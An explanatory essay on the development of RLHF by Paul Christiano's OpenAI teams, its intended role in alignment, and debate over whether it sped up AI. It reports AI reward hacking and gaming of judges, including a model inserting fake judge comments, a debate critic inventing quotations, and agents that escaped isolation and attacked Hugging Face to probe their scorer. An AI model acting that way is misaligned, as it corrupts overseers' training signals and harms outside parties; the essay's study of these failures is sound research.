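# Paul Christiano on the impact of RLHF, and his years at OpenAI

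## What RLHF is and how Christiano's team at OpenAI developed it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system to produce outputs that people rate highly. In the usual version, people pick the better of two outputs, and a separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. The AI system then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Chatbot developers have used the method widely since the early 2020s.

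Paul Christiano is a computer scientist with a PhD from Berkeley who joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He led the research on the paper that first made RLHF practical for modern neural networks, and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to *Paul Christiano*, a short biography from METR, an AI evaluation organisation he once advised. He told the podcast host Daniel Filan that alignment means an AI system is trying to do what people want it to do. He meant RLHF as alignment research, but a method that makes AI do what people want also makes it more useful and easier to sell, and people who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether the work did more good or harm. In a January 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano said it had done more good on balance.

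### Goals that people can judge but cannot write down

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that takes actions) tries things, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. Somebody has to write the rule that determines the reward. This is easy for a video game, which already has a score. It is very hard for a robot learning to scramble an egg, because the rule would have to turn raw sensor readings into a number that rises exactly when the egg is coming along well. If the designer uses a rough approximation instead, the agent will often find behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. Yet anyone watching the robot could tell a good attempt from a bad one.

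One way around this is to demonstrate the task and have the agent imitate it. That fails when people cannot perform the task themselves, such as moving a simulated robot with a very non-human body. Another way is to have a person give the reward directly, but an agent of this kind may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one can score all of it.

Christiano dates his first post on the subject to 2015. Several undated posts, probably from around that time, already contain the main idea. In *Efficient feedback*, on the site Arbital, he considered a question-answering system that people train by rating its answers. He proposed training an "evaluator" to predict the ratings, so that it could do most of the rating. He left open whether the evaluator should give absolute scores or compare answers. *Optimizing with comparisons*, also on Arbital, leans towards comparing, on the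 grounds that a rater often has no absolute sense of how good an option is but can usually tell which of two is better.

### The 2017 method

The first full implementation came from six researchers: Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind, and Tom Brown. The procedure that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe runs in a loop:

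1. The agent acts in its environment, at first more or less at random.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the clip in which better things happen, calls it a tie, or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model adjusts itself to fit all the choices collected so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent, with the reward model's predictions standing in for a game score. The agent's behaviour changes, which yields new clips to compare.

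All of this happens at once. The agent trains without waiting for the person, and the reward model keeps changing during that training.

The mathematics sits in step 3. The reward model gives a number to each moment of behaviour, but the person only ever judges whole clips. To connect the two, the researchers add up the predicted rewards over a clip and assume that the chance of a person preferring it grows exponentially with the sum:

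P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(sum of predicted rewards in clip 1) / [exp(sum of predicted rewards in clip 1) + exp(sum of predicted rewards in clip 2)]

If the rewards in clip 1 add up to 2 and those in clip 2 add up to 1, the probability is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. Only the difference between the sums matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same answer. The formula is a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise choices into scores. Chess ratings use the same idea to estimate who will win from the gap between two players' ratings.

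The reward model then learns by reducing its cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the choices people made:

loss = − (sum over all comparisons) [μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred)]

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose clip 1, the reverse if the person chose clip 2, and both are one half for a tie. Comparisons marked "can't tell" are excluded. In the example, if the person chooses clip 1, the loss for that comparison is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the person chooses clip 2, the loss is about 1.31, and the reward model changes more, towards higher rewards for what happened in clip 2. Over thousands of comparisons, the reward model learns to give higher rewards to the moments people like, even though nobody labelled individual moments.

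The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since raters make mistakes even on easy pairs. This lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71. They trained three reward models instead of one and sent people the pairs on which the three disagreed most. This method of choosing pairs had mixed results, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random.

### What the experiments found

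Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. These already had reward functions, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to grade it afterwards. They also blacked out the on-screen score in the Atari games. Contractors supplied most of the comparisons after reading a sentence or two about each task. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and each experiment required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time in total. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

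On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On one task, with a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better than those of a simulated judge that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. The contractors were told to prefer clips where the robot was standing upright, and this helped more than the official reward's bonus for staying upright.

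The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned a good deal on most of them but often did worse than an agent that could see the score. On *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, it never matched that agent, even with comparisons from the simulated judge. On *Qbert*, the agent trained by real people failed to get past the first level, perhaps because a clip of a second or two from that game is confusing to watch. On the racing game *Enduro*, the agent trained by people beat the one that learned from the score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely earns any reward, but people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences between games are weak evidence.

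The method was really meant for tasks with no reward function. For these tasks, the researchers gave the feedback themselves. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, and another robot learned to run on one leg from 800. These results are demonstrations more than measurements, because there was no true reward to score the robots against.

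One failure occurred when the team collected all the comparisons at the start and then stopped updating the reward model. The agent drifted into behaviour that wasn't in the reward model's training data, and the model predicted reward poorly there. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on forever. The agent was getting a high predicted reward in a way nobody had intended, which researchers now call reward hacking. The team's remedy in 2017 was to keep collecting human comparisons throughout training.

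### How much of this was new

Christiano and his co-authors wrote that others had already considered the basic approach of learning from human preferences. Riad Akrour and colleagues had used it in 2012 and 2014, on small problems and with rewards built from hand-coded features. Aaron Wilson and colleagues had used comparisons between short clips in 2012, though with simulated people making the choices. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER system also learned a reward from a human trainer, in much simpler settings.

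The 2017 team scaled the approach up. Their agents learned *Atari* games from the pixels on the screen and controlled robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, compared with four in Akrour's work. The team gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour had, with less than ten times the human effort, partly because the clips were short. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's announcement of the paper, also described the contribution as scaling up an approach that others had explored. This was a narrower achievement than inventing RLHF, but it was important because most machine learning researchers Christiano had talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical.

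Christiano had considered using only simulated feedback in the paper, to show that an agent could learn from a realistic amount of it. Amodei, his manager at the time, convinced him that going straight to feedback from real people would be more compelling.

### From robots to language models

Christiano wanted to apply the method to language next. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind the company's early language models, helped him build a prototype on LSTMs, the kind of network that language models used before the transformer. The results did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had planned to have a working version in the first half of 2018, and later judged that his schedule was about two and a half times too optimistic.

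Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, got the language work going. Christiano says Irving was more convinced than he was that language models were the place to study RLHF. Both saw RLHF as a first step towards more ambitious schemes in which AI systems would help people judge outputs too difficult for them to judge alone (amplification for Christiano, debate for Irving). In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which had to build much of its own infrastructure while colleagues were still developing GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

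The existing way to adapt a language model to a task was supervised fine-tuning, or imitation. People write examples of good outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar text, word by word. The method is simple and needs no reward model, but it rewards resemblance to the examples, which is only loosely tied to quality. Training may penalize an invented fact no more than an unusual synonym, and the model copies the bad examples along with the good. Christiano had also written in *Efficient feedback* that a system trained this way will not learn to do better than people at things it finds easy, or to admit ignorance where a person would have known the answer.

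A middle way is to have people rate the model's own outputs and then fine-tune it on the best ones, which OpenAI later did too. As a commenter under Christiano's 2023 post pointed out, some people count this as RLHF while others use the term only for reinforcement learning against a reward model, which has made arguments about RLHF's impact harder to follow.

Irving's team published its first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), two years after the Atari paper. The team started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labellers now chose the best of four pieces of text, and the reward model scored a whole response at once. Daniel Ziegler and Nisan Stiennon shared first authorship. Christiano was the contact author, and Irving was listed last, the place that usually goes to the head of a project.

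The major addition was a penalty for straying from the original model. A reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from, and a language model that chases its scores without restraint soon leaves that territory. When Ziegler and colleagues ran the training without the penalty, on a task that rewarded cheerful text, the model wrote things like "easily easily easily!" So they trained it on an adjusted reward:

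R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the response, and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave to it. β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made a response ten times more likely than it was under the original model. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23, and the change is worthwhile only if the response scores at least that much better than the alternatives. Averaged over responses, the penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty also discourages the model from giving the same answer every time.

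The team learned how much the model's fluency depended on the penalty when a coding error flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty overnight. Flipping the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish. With both flipped, the model stayed fluent but was trained toward the lowest possible ratings. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so by the time the researchers woke up, the model was writing nothing else.

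The 2019 results were good on style. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86 to 88% of the time on two tasks, one asking for happy continuations of a story and the other for vivid ones. Summaries went less well. With 60,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to ones people had written 96% of the time, a suspiciously high figure. The model was mostly copying whole sentences from the post, and a crude program that copied the first three sentences did slightly better. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labellers, who had to work fast, were probably checking whether a summary matched the source word for word, and the model had learned to satisfy that check. The algorithm worked, but the feedback measured the wrong thing. Labellers' judgments also differed from the researchers' on stylistic tasks like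 the sentiment one, where two authors picked the same text as best about 60% of the time, but an author and a hired labeller agreed only around 40% of the time.

### The 2020 summaries and the road to InstructGPT

Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. Their follow-up paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), returned to Reddit summaries with larger models, built like GPT-3. The researchers also worked much more closely with the labellers, training them, answering their questions in a shared chat room and checking their work throughout. Collecting feedback continuously had been hard to debug and monitor, so they switched to large batches. Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time when choosing between two summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

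This time the gains were convincing. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only by supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback did better still, and labellers preferred its summaries about 65% of the time even after the researchers corrected for their greater length. It also wrote good summaries of news articles, though it had trained only on Reddit posts.

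Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty and found that quality rose at first and then fell as the model trained harder against the reward model. Past a certain point, the summaries the reward model scored highest were ones that people liked less. The penalty therefore limited the problem seen in the endless *Pong* rallies but did not remove it. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning was also less even than it looks. The fine-tuned models imitated summaries that Reddit users had written quickly under their own posts, while the feedback models learned from thousands of hours of careful paid labelling. A fairer test would have put the same effort into having people write excellent summaries to imitate, but the team said it could not afford one. It therefore remained unclear how much of the advantage came from reinforcement learning and how much from better human data,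 and Christiano's later claim that imitation works nearly as well depends on the answer.

The paper names Christiano as team lead. Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Ziegler are listed first, in random order. Chelsea Voss and Ryan Lowe worked on the project full-time for most of its length, and Irving is thanked for guidance on earlier versions. Christiano thought the method was by then about ready for use in products. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's commercial models, and Lowe came to lead this work, which split off into a separate team. The work produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, after Christiano had left OpenAI at the start of 2021 and Leike had taken over his team.

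Christiano's role was largest in 2017, when he led the research, and in 2020, when he led the team. Irving led the first successful work on language models between those years, and Lowe led the work to bring RLHF into products.

The models in these papers are tiny by 2026 standards, but the basic loop is still in use. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) updates a reward model and a language model step by step as new choices arrive, much as the 2017 team did with Atari. The paper reports that this sharply reduces the feedback needed for training.

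## How RLHF research was meant to help alignment, and whether it has

Christiano never expected RLHF to solve alignment by itself. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published on 25 January 2023, he set out a view he had held since 2015. The simplest plausible way to align an AI system is for people to evaluate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train it to take actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this approach to run into trouble, and perhaps to fail completely. People often can't predict an action's consequences. A system might also behave well only until it was strong enough to take over, when it would be too late to correct it. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn, and its likelihood is hard to judge during training.

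Christiano didn't know whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society. But he noticed that many of the proposed remedies were ways of learning from evaluations that take a lot of resources, so researchers would need to get that kind of learning to work first.

### Why build a method that might fail

Researchers who dismissed training on human judgements as impractical had no interest in the deeper problems it might have. An argument that RLHF would not fix some speculative problem was unlikely to persuade them when nobody had built RLHF or seen the problem. Christiano also thought the safety community was taking weak arguments too seriously. People could reason about how RLHF would eventually fail, but they would learn more by building it and watching what happened.

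Christiano also valued the engineering experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano replied that some of those plans were not much more complex than RLHF in which AI assistants help the raters, and that people can build complicated things in small steps.

Christiano's most specific claim was that harder alignment proposals use the same components as RLHF, above all a reward learned from an expensive overseer. He had worked on two of these proposals, iterated amplification and debate, at OpenAI.

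### Giving the judge some help

In iterated amplification, a person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone, breaks it into smaller questions, gives each one to a copy of an AI system, and combines the answers. At the start the AI knows nothing and the person does all the work. The AI then learns to give the combined answer in a single step. This makes the copies more capable, so the person can use them to answer harder questions in the next round.

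Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The AI learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. However, a hand-coded program stood in for the person, so the experiments couldn't show whether people can split up real questions. The AI also learned by imitation in these tests, but for many real uses the researchers expected to learn a reward model from the assisted person's judgements and train the AI against it, as in RLHF.

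In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and each is trained to win. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing a holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to weigh only the line of argument that the two systems present as decisive, rather than every fact about both places. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

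Complexity theory offers an analogy for how much debate could help. A judge with limited time who checks a single answer can handle problems whose solutions are easy to verify, the class computer scientists call NP. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Real judges and debaters are much less reliable than the analogy assumes.

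People wouldn't have time to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a reward model to predict their verdicts, as in the 2017 work. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits, and the judge was a simple image classifier. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### An early test on whole books

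Christiano's team then tried a version of amplification on a task with real human judges. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes the project, which he and Leike managed. The books were mostly novels and averaged over 100,000 words. If labellers had needed to read a whole book before writing or judging a summary, each piece of data would have cost more than 50 times as much.

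Instead, a program cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. At each level, labellers compared summaries using only the text the model had just summarised. Above the bottom level, this text consisted of AI-written summaries, so labellers could give useful feedback on books they hadn't read.

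The team tested its models on 40 popular books from 2020, with labellers who had read them. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as did some human-written ones. On average, though, the model did much worse than people, and its summaries often read like lists of events. Mistakes in the lower-level summaries carried through to the final one. When a character in *Pride and Prejudice* was asked for her hand in a dance, the model, given only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. Training on every level worked no better than training on a small part of the bottom two, so the hardest judgements, where people relied most on AI help, added little.

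The project did help answer whether reinforcement learning beats imitation when the human data is equally good, which the 2020 summaries had left open. Wu and colleagues had the same trained labellers write example summaries for imitation and compare the model's summaries for reinforcement learning, using single passages and a model with 6 billion parameters. The two kinds of data were about equally useful up to 5,000 to 10,000 examples. Beyond 10,000 to 20,000, extra comparisons helped far more than extra written summaries, and labellers produced comparisons three times as fast.

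Christiano later admitted that he had misjudged when debate and splitting up tasks would start to work. In a comment under his 2023 post, he wrote that he had expected interesting results from models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was off by "about 2 orders of magnitude", or a factor of about 100. He concluded that the most compelling argument against his work's impact was that most of the follow-up to RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3, so alignment researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas that work with small models. This weakens his case considerably, since getting to the follow-up work sooner was one of the main reasons for doing RLHF early.

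### Objections from people worried about AI risk

Some critics argue that RLHF covers up problems. A model can learn to avoid outputs that look bad while still producing bad ones that look fine, and its developers may then stop looking for a deeper fix. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF. They can also train a model using a weak overseer and have a stronger one check its work, which makes it easier to study how models mislead people. He doubted that visible flaws would force developers to find deep solutions, because without RLHF they would use cruder patches.

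Later evidence partly supports both sides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues which found that RLHF can reward convincing but false outputs. Their own experiment at Google DeepMind resembles the one Christiano had suggested, with an AI judge in place of a person. They trained a model to solve maths problems using a weaker model's approval as the reward, and separately checked its answers. Eventually accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had started inserting comments written to look as if they came from the judge or a critic, and it did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training.

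So researchers can study this failure in the laboratory, as Christiano said. But they could see it here only because maths problems have correct answers to check against. RLHF was designed for tasks without such answers, where a developer who relied on the judge would have seen what looked like steady improvement. A human judge might not fall for the same tricks, but could fall for others.

Another objection is that RLHF is less safe than imitation, or than prompting a language model that has only learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever scores well, including strategies nobody thought of. Christiano thought RLHF was probably no more dangerous than these alternatives when the models were equally useful, though he was uncertain and wanted experiments. He also argued that if RLHF does carry special risks, it is better to understand them than to hope nobody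 thinks of using it.

That last argument is strong, because the basic idea was already in the literature before 2017. Newer evidence on the comparison itself counts somewhat against him. Kenton and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which learning to hack rewards led to broader misalignment. Reinforcement learning carries this risk, and training a model to copy good examples would not obviously create it. The study doesn't settle the question, because that would require comparing two equally useful models, one trained each way.

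The most sweeping objection is that training on human evaluations can never align a powerful AI, so a first step is worthless and gives people false hope. Christiano agreed that this would be a powerful argument if true, because most of the benefits he claimed would disappear. But he thought almost all the arguments for failure applied only to systems above human level, and it wasn't clear how far above. He also thought people might find fundamental improvements to RLHF.

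The objection also depends on how likely deceptive alignment is. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because this serves other goals, which it would pursue once it could. Christiano called the chance that this would happen despite simple countermeasures "a completely open empirical question". He thought the existing arguments showed that it was plausible, but couldn't justify 90% confidence rather than 50%.

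In one of the DeepMind experiments, the researchers instructed the model to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction until the model was about as accurate as usual. They describe this as a fairly mild test. A model following a bad instruction is very different from one that has learned a goal of its own and is hiding it, so the result is weak evidence about how likely deceptive alignment is.

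Christiano also warned his own side against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. He said each project needed an argument that it addressed an important failure. The work he favoured included training AI to give correct answers when human overseers can't easily judge them, which debate is meant to do.

### What the debate experiments have found

Early results were poor. According to Kenton and colleagues, Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped judges when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. This fits Christiano's admission that he had expected success with models that were much too small.

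Recent results with people are better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half of these judges to start with a mistaken belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is encouraging, though guessing would have given 50%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer, which the researchers used to imitate the feedback in RLHF, made no significant difference.

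AI judges benefited less reliably. In one test, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on coding and logic problems, and debate helped in the three most capable pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers, and a single critique was nearly as useful as a full debate.

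These studies measure whether debate improves a judge's verdicts. Using debate to train a model is harder, because both debaters can learn to exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their maths training, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level instead of falling. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when they trained on the correct answers. But the critic needed a strict word limit, because without one it won almost every debate by writing at length. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the other side. The researchers think that exploiting the judge is the default outcome of debate training.

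This modestly supports Christiano's view that people can improve on basic RLHF. It is weaker support for having developed RLHF early, because DeepMind used a ready-made language model as the judge and did not train a reward model on human choices. Christiano had foreseen this, writing in 2023 that AI might later predict people's judgements well enough without new human data. If debate ends up working that way, it shares less with the 2017 method than his original argument suggested.

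### Agents that attacked their scorer

The largest recent case of reward hacking involved training in which software scores an agent's work, for example by running tests on the code it writes. This is a different kind of training from RLHF.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They could already generate the hidden strings but believed the scorer would also check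 how they got them. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, and went ahead because they thought it would help the group cheat.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, and also traces the behaviour to training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a security hole, copied the hidden original and received a reward, which reinforced the cheating. OpenAI later found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the incident. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

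The agents tried to tamper with their records to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers, so the incident is poor evidence that training on human ratings teaches models to deceive people. If anything, it illustrates the problem that led Christiano to work on human feedback, which is that it is easy to make mistakes when writing a score into software. But adding human judgement only helps if the people judging are harder to fool than the software.

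In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can. He said it had long seemed possible in theory that this would lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks. He now thought public evidence from recent incidents suggested this was "not just a theoretical possibility". He didn't name the incidents, and his remark applies to reinforcement learning in general, not just RLHF.

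It also leaves open his 2023 question about deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model would behave well during training, whereas OpenAI's agents were already cheating during training and often wrote in their reasoning that they were doing so. Christiano had hoped researchers would learn from this sort of failure by studying real systems, but OpenAI understood the extent of the cheating only after the break-in.

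## Whether RLHF research sped up AI development

Some people who worry about advanced AI think RLHF research has left the world less time to prepare for it. They argue that RLHF made language models more useful, which made ChatGPT a success, and that this success brought money and competitors into AI, so powerful systems will arrive sooner. Christiano disputed each step in his January 2023 post and in a long exchange in the comments, mostly with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong.

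Christiano started from the view that safety research usually accounts for a small part of AI progress. Few people do it, they aren't trying to speed anything up, and each extra researcher in a crowded field adds less than the last. He accepted that a particular project could be an exception, but thought most critics hadn't looked closely enough at the details to show that RLHF was one.

### How much RLHF adds to imitation

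Christiano wrote that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue at the time. He thought that imitation worked nearly as well and that developers could fix the most obvious problems in cruder ways.

OpenAI had compared the methods itself in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, which describes three stages of training. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that labellers had written. Labellers then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which saved time because ranking four answers gives six pairs to learn from and ranking nine gives 36. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the fine-tuned model further by reinforcement learning.

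In this last stage, OpenAI added a term to the reward and penalty from the 2019 work:

objective = average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ × average of [log π(ordinary text)]

The penalty now applies to straying from the supervised model, π_SFT. The new term, weighted by γ, rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. OpenAI added it because RLHF alone had made the model worse at some standard language tests. This fits Christiano's view that RLHF makes models more useful without directly adding the abilities that make AI dangerous.

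Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A blog post from the time, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, recommended the work even to people interested only in capabilities, because the smaller model matched one about a hundred times larger. But GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so much of the gain may have come from the supervised stage. Labellers rated the supervised models above GPT-3, and the RLHF models above both. The blog post also suggested separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the human data, which had already been a problem in the 2020 work on summaries.

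Two models that OpenAI sold to developers in 2022 allow a closer comparison. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons and thought the difference was real but modest. Another commenter had found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive, and found ChatGPT much better on the day it launched. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models. And because text-davinci-002 also learned from human ratings, the comparison can't show how a model would have done without them.

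Habryka thought a better test came in February 2023, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method had produced a chatbot that wasn't commercially viable. The evidence is poor because it depends on Branwen's guess. Sydney could also search the web, and users tried to plant pages for it to find. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 did not.

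Christiano's claim did have a weakness. As one commenter suggested, RLHF might improve the typical answer only slightly but do much more to prevent the worst ones. Comparisons of ordinary answers would not show this benefit, which matters a lot to companies deciding whether to release a chatbot. Habryka added that it would be very hard to write enough examples to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things. Christiano replied that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because the models underneath them were much weaker.

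Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about AI risk, also stresses bad behaviour. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he compares ChatGPT with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to post offensive messages. Had ChatGPT behaved like Tay, he argues, newspapers would still be giving AI only minor coverage. He calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist", and thinks Christiano only partly faced up to how much his own work would hasten dangerous systems. The comparison shows the value of a well-behaved chatbot, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI needed reinforcement learning to build one, a claim Christiano disputed.

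In OpenAI's book-summary project, imitation also fell behind once there was plenty of data. Christiano's claim is therefore most plausible for the average quality of a chatbot's answers in early 2023, and less plausible for a developer with plenty of data or a strong need to avoid embarrassing failures.

Reinforcement learning has since become much more important. In late 2024, developers began releasing "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step. Rewarding these models when software confirms that an answer is right has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. It would now be wrong to claim that imitation nearly matches reinforcement learning in general. But Christiano was writing about RLHF, and training reasoning models this way doesn't need people to compare answers, so its success isn't evidence that RLHF was important. RLHF research may have contributed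 indirectly by giving OpenAI early experience of running reinforcement learning on language models, though it is hard to say how much.

Imitation is still useful for spreading these abilities. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also trained smaller models to copy R1's written solutions. This worked better than training a small model directly by reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek had needed reinforcement learning to create R1.

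### Whether others would have built it anyway

Christiano also said that somebody else would have developed RLHF once it became valuable. In an October 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described it as a very simple and natural idea that he had expected to happen at some point. He said his own contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration".

Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka wasn't persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if colleagues had argued that it would speed up AI. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations without close ties to Christiano, and he didn't count Anthropic because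 many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

DeepMind does not quite fit Habryka's test either, because Irving was one of the senior researchers on Sparrow, an RLHF-trained chatbot that DeepMind described two months before ChatGPT's release. This leaves little direct evidence about how long RLHF would have taken to develop without Christiano and his collaborators. But other groups had already trained models to follow instructions without reinforcement learning, so some kind of useful chatbot was probably coming soon anyway.

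If others would soon have done the same work, the harm from doing it early is small, but so is the benefit. One commenter concluded that Christiano's work must have had no net effect. Someone replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner. Christiano similarly argued that his team did RLHF before it was commercially important, which gave alignment researchers a head start on the next problem without making products arrive much earlier. If so, the benefit would outweigh the harm, though the head start was less valuable than he had expected because most of the follow-up work needed larger models.

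### What ChatGPT was worth

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano at first thought the figure was unreasonable. He gave more credit to ChatGPT's ease of use and its design as a conversational assistant, and thought a version trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also thought people had failed to notice how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and expected them to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

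Habryka then guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 to $500 billion, including spending inside companies like Google and Microsoft. He assumed that the total varied by about 50% from year to year, and that AI products explained half of this variation. That attributed $50 to $125 billion to AI products. $10 billion would be 8 to 20% of that, which he considered a reasonable share for the most successful AI product to date. When analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

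Another commenter thought the total was much too high. He calculated that with $50 billion, one large company could hire about 55,000 people and pay for their equipment, but these companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each. He guessed that the big companies would spend about $50 billion combined.

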